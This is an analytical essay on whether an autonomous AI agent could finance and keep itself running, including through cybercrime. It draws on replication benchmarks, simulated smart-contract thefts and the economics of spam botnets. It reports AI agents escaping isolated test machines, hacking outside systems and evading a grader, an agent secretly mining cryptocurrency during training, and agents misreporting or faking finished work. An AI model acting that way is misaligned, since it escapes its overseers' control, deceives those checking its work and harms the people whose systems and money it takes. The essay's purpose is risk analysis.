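# Could an autonomous AI agent finance and sustain itself through illicit online markets?

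## What a self-supporting AI agent would need

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages, and other software carries them out. A person or company rents the computers, pays for the model and holds the accounts, and can normally stop the agent by no longer paying. A rogue agent, meaning one that no person or organisation controls, would have to pay its own bills without a legal identity or a bank account. Crime is one possible source of money, since criminals already trade with each other online under false names.

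The underground economy consists of markets where criminals trade goods and services. Few of them do everything themselves. One may sell stolen passwords, while another rents out a botnet, a network of hijacked computers and other devices under one operator's command. Bulletproof hosting companies rent out servers and ignore or resist complaints about crime, so a fraudulent website can stay online after someone reports it. Criminals then need a cash-out, the step that turns their proceeds into money somebody can spend. Police forces and technology companies respond with takedowns, coordinated actions that seize or disable criminal infrastructure. They look for chokepoints, stages that most of a business depends on and that few firms or authorities control. Lawful companies also run identity checks, known as "know your customer" (KYC) checks, to establish who is buying from them.

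"Botnet" ordinarily means a network of hijacked machines, whatever software controls them. The news article *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) uses the word more loosely, to mean a network of AI bots linked together with malware.

### The 2023 definition

The question of whether an agent could live off its own earnings entered AI safety testing in 2023, through the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a cluster of four abilities. A system has it to the extent that it can, without help:

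- make money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime";
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another.

The team deliberately left escape off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still apply if the weights were leaked or stolen, since anyone could then run the model and it would not need to escape. They were worried about scale, because once a system can pay for copies of itself, an assessment of what it might do has to allow for years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. At that scale, even unsophisticated crimes such as blackmail and ransomware could do serious harm.

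The researchers built four agents on the GPT-4 and Claude models of the day and gave them 12 tasks meant to be easier than surviving in the wild. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting student, with a human intercepting the emails. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing trial, one agent researched a different person with the same name as its target. The agents often failed to open accounts with ordinary web services, so for most tasks they were given the account credentials.

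Those models are long obsolete, so their scores don't show what agents can do now, but the definition has lasted better. Later test suites, such as the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, break the same cluster of abilities into smaller skills, and researchers have since had models copy themselves between machines in experiments. But a list of abilities leaves out prices. An agent that can earn money and rent a server might still earn too little to pay for the server.

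### Income against costs, copies against shutdowns

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define such an agent as an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending its own resources, without ongoing human involvement in its operation. They consider such systems a near-term possibility and reduce the economics to two inequalities.

The first is a break-even condition. Over some period, say a week, expected revenue must at least equal the cost of operating:

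$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

$R$ is the agent's total revenue over the period, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is its expected, or average, value. $C_{\text{inf}}$ is the cost of inference, or running the model to produce each piece of text or decision. $C_{\text{tool}}$ covers outside software and services that charge for use. $C_{\text{cloud}}$ is rent for servers and storage. $C_{\text{tx}}$ is the fee on cryptocurrency payments, which the paper predicts such agents will rely on because whoever holds a cryptocurrency wallet's key can control it, while banks require a named person. $C_{\text{retry}}$ is the cost of calls to the model and other services in failed attempts.

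This formula uses expected values, so an agent whose income arrives in rare large sums can satisfy the inequality on average and still run out of money in a month with little income. Qu and colleagues have the agent hold reserves for this reason. The formula also suits lawful online work better than crime, because its transaction term covers only payment fees. Somebody usually takes a share when criminal income is cashed out, and cheating by customers and partners can reduce it further. For a criminal agent, $R$ would have to mean the money it could actually spend on servers, which may be a good deal less than what victims or buyers handed over.

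Meeting the condition does not make an agent hard to stop. As Qu and colleagues point out, a self-funding agent that lives on one host or behind one account goes dark when the host or account does, however much is in its wallet. Hence the second inequality, a persistence condition:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ is the rate at which new working copies come online, and $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ is the rate at which existing copies go down. "Takedown" here means any shutdown of a copy, including a routine account suspension, though the term usually refers to large police operations. A copy that starts but cannot reach its model or earn money does not count toward $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$.

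The inequality resembles the condition for a small animal population to grow, and the standard model of such populations shows that meeting it doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose that each copy starts new copies at a constant rate $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ and is shut down at a constant rate $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$, independently of the others. If $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ is higher, the expected number of copies grows exponentially. But a line that begins with a single copy dies out with probability $\lambda_{\text{takedown}} / \lambda_{\text{spawn}}$, because it can lose all its copies while it has only a few. If the spawn rate were twice the takedown rate, half of all such lines would die out.

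It is also optimistic to assume that copies fail independently, because copies that share a model supplier, a hosting company or a wallet can all fail at the same time. A comparison of average rates doesn't account for this.

The two inequalities are linked, although the paper states them separately, because new copies cost money to set up. An agent that only breaks even can't pay for replacements, so it fails the persistence condition as soon as anyone starts shutting copies down. To persist, the average copy must earn a surplus over its lifetime that exceeds the full cost of getting a replacement to work. Defenders can therefore cut the agent's income, make each new copy more expensive to establish, or shorten the time that a copy lasts.

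Qu and colleagues accept that a self-supporting agent is too expensive for now, but they reply that costs are falling and that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all of the time. They also think that control by cloud companies and governments will affect how common such agents are without ruling them out. Both replies seem fair, but they support only the claim that some agent might get by for a while, which is much weaker than the claim that a line of agents could keep going while people try to stop it. Qu and colleagues also suggest that an agent seeking revenue might discover that illicit work pays substantially better than lawful work. Their evidence is that people already use language models for spam and phishing, which does not show how much profit an agent would make from either.

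### One week's accounts

Two figures from the same paper allow a rough estimate. The Chinese developer MiniMax advertises a running cost of about one dollar an hour for its M2.5 model, or about 168 dollars for a week of continuous use. Another AI agent reportedly wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars within one week. An agent with that running cost and that income would have a surplus of about 32 dollars for the week.

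That surplus is very small. If the 200 dollars came in four equal payments and the blogging platform withheld one, income would drop to 150 dollars and the agent would end the week 18 dollars short. If the platform withheld a single payment of the full amount, the agent would be short 168 dollars, more than five ordinary weeks' surplus. Platforms have reasons to withhold money from an account with 2,000 machine-written posts. Even if every payment arrived, an agent whose copies lasted four weeks on average would have only 128 dollars to set up each successor, including failed attempts.

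Neither figure deserves much weight, though. The income figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the person who built the agent. It covers only the first week, before costs, and works out at about ten cents a post.

The figure of a dollar an hour is MiniMax's claim about its own product, and it covers only inference, the first of the five terms. It assumes a model writing continuously at 100 tokens a second, a token being a word or a piece of one. At the company's list price, the writing accounts for about 86 cents, which leaves 14 cents an hour for everything the model reads. Agents read a great deal because they reread their instructions and earlier steps before each new action. According to the same announcement, M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens and took 22.8 minutes per task on a standard programming test. At list prices, that comes to roughly 2.80 to 3.50 dollars an hour, or 470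 to 590 dollars a week, before any discount for text that the system has stored from earlier steps. The 200 dollars of blogging income would cover less than half of that.

The example could also overstate the cost. MiniMax offers the same model at half the speed for 30 cents an hour, or about 50 dollars a week, and a slow agent might be good enough for some kinds of work. The inference bill alone could plausibly vary by a factor of ten depending on how the agent works. The example therefore can't establish whether such an agent would make or lose money, but it does show that the result depends heavily on small changes in either number.

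*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by samiopenlife on a blog written in the voice of an agent, gives a less flattering account. It describes 79 days on a budget of $30 a day and a single paid job, a small bot for an early client. This is also weak evidence, because nobody else vouches for the figures and the sum spent is just the daily budget multiplied by the number of days. Reports of failure are still useful, though, because builders have more reason to post about a good week than a bad one.

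### Whose model, and whose machines

The agent in the example buys inference, and its choice of seller also matters because a seller can stop serving it.

Many of the strongest models run only on computers that their developer controls or has approved. An agent built on one of these must send each request to the company. If the company revokes the account or withdraws the model, the agent stops working, and having money or spare copies elsewhere won't help. OpenAI withdrew a model after a serious incident in July 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it.

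M2.5 is an open-weight model, as The Decoder noted when MiniMax released it, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. A developer can't recall such a model once copies are in circulation, so it couldn't shut down an agent that had its own copy by withdrawing the model. The agent would still need machines powerful enough to run the model, and it would have to rent, borrow or steal them. The dollar-an-hour figure is the price of using M2.5 through MiniMax, which can close an account like any other company. A single agent renting its own hardware could face quite different costs.

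Experts disagree about how hard it would be for an AI agent to find hardware to run on. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI system might arrange to run on an outside provider's machines, and then "there's no one to turn you off". He said it could then spread by hacking more hardware or finding money. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the idea of a model popping up in one country after another "completely unrealistic", because the smartest current models need massive data centres and few places in the world could host them.

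Thickstun and Aguirre may be talking about different agents. Thickstun's point is strongest for the leading companies' own models, whose weights an agent would first have to steal and then host. It is weaker for open-weight models, which trail the best ones by some months and can be considerably smaller. Aguirre's point leaves out the company that rents out the computing power, which can switch it off once it notices what it is hosting or the bill goes unpaid.

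### Breaking out and staying out

Several incidents in 2026 made this less hypothetical. In March, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported on a research paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team had found an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency during training without authorisation. Mining means earning coins by lending computing power to the network that records payments. Of the year's incidents, this came closest to an agent seeking an income. But the developer pays for running an agent during training, so the incident doesn't show whether mining could have covered the agent's costs.

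The July incident was much larger. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of its usual safeguards turned down, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around this isolation, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents that took part between July 7 and 13 at about 1,200. An OpenAI security alert flagged the activity on July 19. The company began stopping the tests, traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents the next day, and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

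The agents were trying to pass the test, not to make money. OpenAI explains that most already had the answers by cheating but believed the automatic grader would also check how they got them, so much of the hacking was an attempt to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the grader did not make. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports a similar case, in which thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

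Some specialists object to calling the July agents "rogue". Alan Woodward said no when Scientific American asked whether they had really run amok. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Ortutay that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" in badly secured surroundings. That is a reasonable correction about motives, but motives matter less for self-support than who could still turn the agents off, and in July OpenAI could. The agents broke out in the sense that they reached systems they had no permission to enter, and the incident is strong evidence that current agents can do this. A lasting escape would mean that they kept running after their developer tried to stop them, on machines it did not control. OpenAI was paying to run the models during the incident, so the incident tested neither the break-even condition nor the persistence condition.

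It is still a little uncertain how the episode ended. The outside investigators looked only at the week of July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted, and agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters after that. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up hidden deployments inside the company, or even having copied out their own weights. Patel doubts that they did either, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* had earlier proposed sorting AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. A rogue agent would have to earn or steal what it needs to run only if it were on outside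 hardware. One hidden inside an AI company would use the company's electricity and chips, and would have no bills to pay until somebody found it.

No confirmed case of that kind has turned up. In April, Qu and colleagues wrote of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents. They listed partial ones, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Most of these depend on a single source of income, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in one platform's rules could end that income.

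## What tests and incidents show about agents earning money

Researchers have mostly tested the parts of self-support separately. Some have tested whether agents can open accounts and rent servers, while others have had agents steal simulated money, do freelance projects or run a shop. The break-even condition requires comparing income with the cost of running the model, but few of these studies do so. People also supplied most of what the agents started with, and usually stepped in when something broke.

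### Renting servers and failing identity checks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a broad set of replication tests in 2025. The design of AISI's *RepliBench* starts from the outcome that worried the researchers, an agent copying itself across the internet, and works backwards to the abilities it would need. They adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes, and arrived at four domains:

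- obtaining weights, or getting the model's own parameters out of the system that holds them;
- replicating onto compute, or installing a working copy on new machines;
- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies;
- persistence, or keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

These domains contain 20 task families and 86 individual tasks. AISI ran seven leading models on them in a closed environment, simulating payment processors and cloud companies where it could. In one family, the agent has to sign up for a cloud account and pass simulated email and text-message verification.

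The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them when AISI counted only the hardest variants. The scoring is lenient, though. It uses a measure known as pass@10, which counts a task as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If $p$ is the chance of success on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

A model that succeeds in only one attempt out of 15 would therefore pass about half the time. This scoring method is a sensible way to test whether a model has an ability at all, but it is a poor guide to cost, because an agent funding itself would also have to pay for its failed attempts.

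Obtaining resources was one of the models' stronger areas. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose suitably sized machines and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple simulated identity check, and AISI concluded that without human help they would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system.

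Most of the successes AISI describes, such as renting a server, involve spending money. The only evidence of earning involves simulated people, who had no real savings to lose and no bank to question them. A good score in this domain therefore suggests that an agent with money could buy computing power, but leaves it rather unclear where the money would come from.

The scores may also understate what the models could do. Some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action. Others recognized the simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. This reluctance comes from training, and another model might not have it. AISI also expected results on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the tests.

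Later results show fast progress. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were still better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies or keeping access to machines. The published trend gives no separate figure for the identity check, so success on that indispensable step could still be near zero despite the higher average.

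AISI's most recent published RepliBench results appear to date from the third quarter of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the weaknesses measured then may be gone. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is reason for particular caution about the low scores for getting into and staying on other machines.

### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

A December 2025 study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues is more informative about income because it gives dollar figures for both earnings and costs. The researchers did the work through MATS, a research training programme, and Anthropic's fellowship scheme. They had agents look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency according to fixed rules, without a person approving each payment. A flaw can let an outsider take the money directly, so the value of a simulated theft is fairly clear. All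 the thefts took place on simulated copies of blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, so no real money moved.

The team collected 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, ten models between them robbed 207 of these, for a total of 550.1 million dollars. Many of the real thefts were public knowledge before the models' training data ended, so the models might have been remembering the answers. Of the contracts that attackers had robbed after that date, three models robbed 19, just over half, and took up to 4.6 million dollars. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, robbed 13 of the 20 contracts it was eligible for and took 3.7 million.

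The 4.6 million dollars has attracted more attention than it deserves as evidence that an agent could support itself. Two of the 19 flaws account for 92% of it, leaving an average of about 22,000 dollars for each of the others. More importantly, somebody had already robbed every contract in the set, so the total is little guide to the cost of searching for vulnerable ones. Xiao and colleagues say they cannot calculate a profit from these contracts because they chose them for being vulnerable.

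So they ran another experiment that included the search. On October 3, 2025, two agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, examined 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, and the simulated thefts came to $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which left a surplus of $218, about 6% of the cost.

This figure is much more directly relevant to breaking even because it includes the cost of the 2,847 searches that found nothing. The two flaws were worth about 2,500 dollars and about 1,200 dollars, and if a rival had taken either one first, the surplus would have become a loss.

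Other hackers also found both flaws. While the researchers were trying to arrange to rescue the money exposed by the larger flaw, an anonymous, well-meaning hacker rescued it first and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about 1,000 dollars.

An agent's income would also depend on how often it could repeat the exercise. The contracts had been launched over six months. If a similar batch appeared every six months and yielded the same takings at the same cost, the surplus would average a little over $8 a week. This estimate is crude because the experiment captured a single day and the sums at stake fluctuate widely. The larger flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was exposed to it.

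The 3,476 dollars also covers only the use of the model, not servers, transaction fees or any losses at cash-out. The researchers supplied access to the models, the software tools, the list of contracts and a starting balance of one million units of the blockchain's own currency, which would have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars at 2025 prices. The money was simulated, and the thefts may have needed very little of it, but the experiment was not designed to test what an agent could do with no starting money.

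Xiao and colleagues expect attacks to become more profitable. The money taken in simulated attacks on contracts robbed in 2025 had doubled about every 1.3 months over the preceding year, although they think this pace will slow. The amount of text a Claude model had to process for each successful theft had fallen by roughly two thirds over four generations. Stronger models should also find flaws that earlier ones missed.

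These trends are real, but they don't translate directly into income for one agent. A flaw generally yields money only once, to whoever exploits it first, and every other thief can also search more cheaply. So can developers, and the researchers released their benchmark partly so that developers could check contracts before launching them. The study shows that an agent's thefts could cover its model costs in late 2025, at least on paper. Whether the margin has since widened depends on how quickly attackers and defenders have adopted the same tools, which the study could not measure.

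### Freelance work

Lawful work is a useful comparison because an agent that could support itself that way would have less need of crime. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures whether agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork and include architectural drawings, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The average project was worth 632.60 dollars and took a person 28.9 hours, while the medians were 200 dollars and 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's.

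When the index came out in 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score had risen more than sixfold in under a year, but Fable 5 still fell short on about five projects in six.

Each project in the July tests had a spending limit, so income can be roughly compared with cost. The last column below assumes that the projects each model completed were of average value.

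| Model | Projects completed to standard | Spending limit per project | Expected income per project tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | about $100 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | about $53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | about $40 |

On these assumptions, all three models come out near break-even, and the most capable one has the largest shortfall if it spends up to its limit. The true costs were probably lower, since the testers chose limits that most projects would not reach, but the true income could easily be lower too. If the models succeeded mainly on projects near the median of $200, Fable 5 would earn about $32 for each project it tried. An agent could do better by taking only the kinds of work it was good at, if it could tell which those were.

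There is some evidence that an autonomous agent couldn't finance itself. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output, and added a separate critic agent to send work back for revision. It also built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, while the actual 3D model beside it was malformed. A freelancer who delivered that work would probably have to refund the client.

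The agents also began with advantages that a freelancer has to acquire. Each received a project that a client had already commissioned, with the instructions and files attached. It could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and had a powerful graphics processor when the project needed one. The index excludes jobs that require dealing directly with clients, and the agents didn't have to win a client's trust or collect payment. The scores are therefore good evidence of the quality of the agents' work, but weak evidence of whether they could find enough work to support themselves.

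### Shops and self-funding agents

The best-documented shop run by an AI model did poorly at first. In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison records in *Project Vend* that the instructions told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius because the agent had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

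Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which had newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also had a manager, another Claude agent named Seymour Cash. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic gives the manager little credit for this. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The procedures and research tools seem to have helped more. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to build a self-supporting agent, because procedures such as checklists cost little.

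The profits are hard to interpret, however, because Anthropic discusses prices, stock and sales but gives no figure for the cost of running the models. The two agents sometimes spent all night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which an agent covering its own inference costs would have had to pay for. The business consisted of a few small fridges, so the cost of running the models could determine whether it made money at all.

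People also did a good deal of the work. They delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and a human checked every purchase because Claudius could not make payments itself. Staff stopped the agents from signing a contract for the future delivery of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids. They also had to intervene when Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, based on votes that another employee had invented. There was also little risk of bankruptcy, since the response to early losses was an upgrade and more shops.

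The customers were mostly Anthropic employees who tried to trick Claudius for fun, and Anthropic thinks the models' training to be helpful made them easy targets. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a shop in their newsroom for further testing, also found ways to get things free. An agent dealing with professional scammers would presumably do worse, unless it had learned to be much less accommodating.

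Agents launched publicly and told to fund themselves come closer to the real situation, but their track records are poor. The agent in samiopenlife's account got one paid job in 79 days and ran on a daily budget it had not earned. Truth Terminal and the similar projects that Qu and colleagues list have done better with joke cryptocurrencies. Their income depends on buyers who find an AI with a wallet amusing, or who hope to resell the coins to someone who does. This income is real, but it requires publicity, which a rogue agent trying to avoid shutdown would have good reason to avoid. The novelty may also wear off as more agents try the same thing.

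### Mining on somebody else's hardware

In the Alibaba-affiliated case that Axios reported in March 2026, by contrast, nobody had asked the agent for money. The research team was training an agent called ROME to carry out programming tasks by trial and error. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), early one morning the firewall protecting the training servers flagged a burst of suspicious traffic, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers assumed that somebody had broken in or that they had set up the network badly.

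The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared their times with its own records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code. It also found that the agent had started the activity itself, diverting graphics processors from training to mining and opening an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The agent had not been told to do this and did not need to for any of its tasks.

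The paper calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools freely. "Instrumental" usually describes something done because it helps with another aim, but the paper does not identify an aim that the coins would have served, and ROME had no expenses to cover. The paper's account does not include how much was mined, who would have received the coins, or whether the agent could have spent them. ROME may have been doing something like saving up, but it could equally have been repeating a pattern from the code it had learned from.

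The incident does show that an agent can start a money-making activity without being told to. None of the tests above could show this, because the agents in them were instructed to make money. The mining was an added cost for the researchers, who were paying for the hardware. An ordinary security product caught the agent, although the team took some time to believe what the alerts meant.

### From separate tasks to months of operation

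An agent that passed all of these tests might still be unable to support itself. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model with a perfect RepliBench score might not be able to replicate in the real world, and might never try. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reach a similar conclusion about the Remote Labor Index and two other benchmarks of paid work. They expect higher scores to accompany greater usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for even high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

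Even an agent that could stay active for days, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, would have to deal with the consequences of its earlier failures if it lived on its earnings. A test normally gives each attempt a fresh start. Outside a test, a provider that rejected the agent's documents might close the account, and a client who received bad work might keep the money and warn others. Ten attempts at the same task could then be much less likely to produce a success than the pass@10 formula implies, because the first failure would make the other nine harder.

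Small risks of failure also add up over time. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each week of making a mistake it can't recover from, such as losing access to its wallet or its only server. Its chance of lasting 26 weeks is $0.95^{26}$, or about 26%. For an even chance, it would need to keep the weekly risk below about 2.6%. An agent with savings and spare copies could recover from more mistakes.

Tests with a handful of attempts can't reliably detect small risks of a fatal mistake. An agent with a 10% chance of making one each week would complete ten separate one-week trials without a failure about 35% of the time, and so appear perfectly reliable. It would have only about a 6% chance of lasting six months.

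## How much illegal online businesses earn

The best evidence on criminal income comes from businesses that people ran, some of them for years. Researchers have infiltrated botnets and counted what passed through them, studied databases that leaked from criminal firms, and traced payments on blockchains. An infiltrator usually sees a small part of an operation and has to estimate the rest. A leaked database can cover all of one firm's sales, but it doesn't cover other firms, and somebody may have altered the records before releasing them. A blockchain lists every payment but no names, so analysts have to infer which came from victims.

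These methods can give very different answers. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues) cites two earlier estimates of the online trade in unlicensed medicines. One was about 86,000 orders a month across seven leading pharmacy businesses, and the other, by a different team using a different technique, was more than 640,000.

McCoy and colleagues used leaked sales records to check the method behind the lower figure. In this method, a researcher places two orders some time apart and treats the difference between the order numbers as the number of orders in between. This overcounts, because some customers abandon their purchases and some cards fail. The records showed 8% to 35% fewer orders than the method implied. But the researchers who devised the method had also assumed an average order of $100, when the real averages were between $115 and $135. The two errors happened to partly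 cancel, so the revenue estimates came within 6% of the truth for one business and 13% for another.

### From 28 sales to 3.5 million dollars

In 2008, a team of computer scientists infiltrated the Storm botnet and made a much-quoted measurement of what spam earns. Storm's controllers sent instructions to infected computers through a layer of intermediate machines. The team ran eight of these machines and changed the links in the messages that passed through them, so that anyone who clicked on an advertisement for Storm's pharmacy reached a harmless copy of the website. The team sold nothing, but it could count the people who reached the purchase page.

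| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 | 0.000008% |

About one in every 12.4 million messages led to a sale. Of the 28 customers, 27 wanted male-enhancement products. Together, the customers would have spent $2,731.88, an average of close to $100 per order.

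The team used this to estimate annual revenue. The campaign was active on 19 of 26 days, so it earned a little over $140 per active day. The team estimated that it had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, based on the share of infected machines that connected to its intermediates. Dividing by 0.015 gives roughly $9,500 a day for the whole botnet, or about $3.5 million a year if it earned that much every day.

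This estimate assumes that the botnet advertises the pharmacy every day. If it took the same breaks as it did during the study, the daily average would be about $7,000 and the annual total about $2.6 million. The estimate also rests on only 28 purchases. If purchases arrive at random, that count is consistent with a true average of about 19 to 40, which would put the annual figure between $2.3 million and $5.1 million even if every other assumption held. The team warned other researchers not to apply its conversion rates elsewhere.

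The Storm calculation also treats reaching a purchase page as paying, which overstates revenue. In the two largest businesses that McCoy and colleagues studied, 9% of sales never led to a successful payment. But the calculation leaves out repeat customers, who brought in 27% of revenue at one of those businesses and 38% at the other. This omission probably lowers the estimate by more than the failed payments raise it.

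More seriously, the $3.5 million is what customers would have spent, and the spammers would have kept only part of it. Spammers usually advertised for a pharmacy that supplied the drugs and paid them a commission. The Storm team assumed an even split, which left the spammers $1.75 million a year before costs.

Those costs could easily have exceeded the income. At the time, sending spam reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages. Sending these 350 million at that price would have cost more than $25,000, while a spammer who kept half the sales revenue would have received less than $1,400. The team calculated that paying someone else to send the spam would be profitable only if the price fell to a twentieth of that rate. It inferred that Storm's owners were probably advertising the pharmacy for themselves, in which case their main expense was the labour of perhaps two or three good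 programmers.

The leaked records offer a partial check on the Storm estimate. McCoy and colleagues found that Storm's operator, who also ran a second botnet, received only $169,000 over almost three years for directly advertising the sites of one large pharmacy business. That is about a tenth of the $1.75 million the estimate implies for a single year. The operator may also have advertised for other pharmacies or rented out the botnet, so the records don't refute the estimate, but they are a reason not to treat it as known income.

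The main business of Cutwail's operators was renting out their botnet, which sent nearly half of the world's spam at its peak in 2009. In August 2010, researchers persuaded hosting companies to shut down more than 20 of its control servers, and some of the companies gave them access to the contents. The databases recorded 1.7 trillion attempts to send a message since June 2009, of which mail servers had accepted 517 billion. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and others on the research team, estimates that the operators made a profit of $1.7 million to $4.2 million over that period.

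The researchers had excellent records of the messages but no financial records, so they took prices from a private forum for spammers. Sending a million messages cost $100 to $500, but customers could also rent a botnet that could send 100 million messages a day for $10,000 a month. At full capacity, the rental works out to about $3.33 per million messages. At that rate, 517 billion messages would have brought in $1.72 million, which matches the low end of the profit estimate. At $100 per million, they would have brought in about $52 million. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the discount customers got, which the researchers could not determine from the servers.

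The researchers had access to between half and two thirds of the active control servers, so the real volume was probably higher. They also estimated that the operators regularly spent $1,500 to $15,000 to replace infected machines they had lost. A few million dollars seems a reasonable guess for an operation of this size, but this was one of the largest botnets of its day.

### Revenue and profit in leaked accounts

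Leaked ledgers come closest to showing profit. *PharmaLeaks* uses records that became public because the owners of rival pharmacy businesses fell out and hacked each other. The records cover more than $185 million in sales, with $173 million from two sister businesses between January 2007 and April 2010 and $12 million from a smaller rival in about a year.

Forging the databases would have been a lot of work, since the larger ones contained more than 140 linked tables. McCoy and colleagues had also bought from all three businesses during earlier research, and they found all their orders in the records with the correct details. They could not rule out that somebody had changed individual entries, but the totals are probably sound.

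The smaller business also left monthly balance sheets. Its revenue from March to September 2010 was $7.8 million, which went on the following:

| Use of the money | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Commissions to advertisers | 38.1% |
| Drugs and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Other costs of individual sales | 1.9% |
| Staff, servers, marketing, fines and other overheads | 12.8% |
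| Left for the owners | 16.3% |

The owners kept about $1.3 million over the seven months. Managers of the sister businesses mentioned margins of 10% to 20% in their chat messages to each other, so the 16.3% margin was probably fairly normal. But it varied a lot from month to month. The owners kept more than 30% in their best month and lost money in at least one other, after they could no longer process card payments for controlled drugs.

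Even these accounts may slightly overstate profits. Payment companies commonly held back 10% of the proceeds for up to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and the managers of the sister businesses assumed they might never receive that money. Holdbacks like these can leave a business short of cash to pay its suppliers even when it is profitable on paper.

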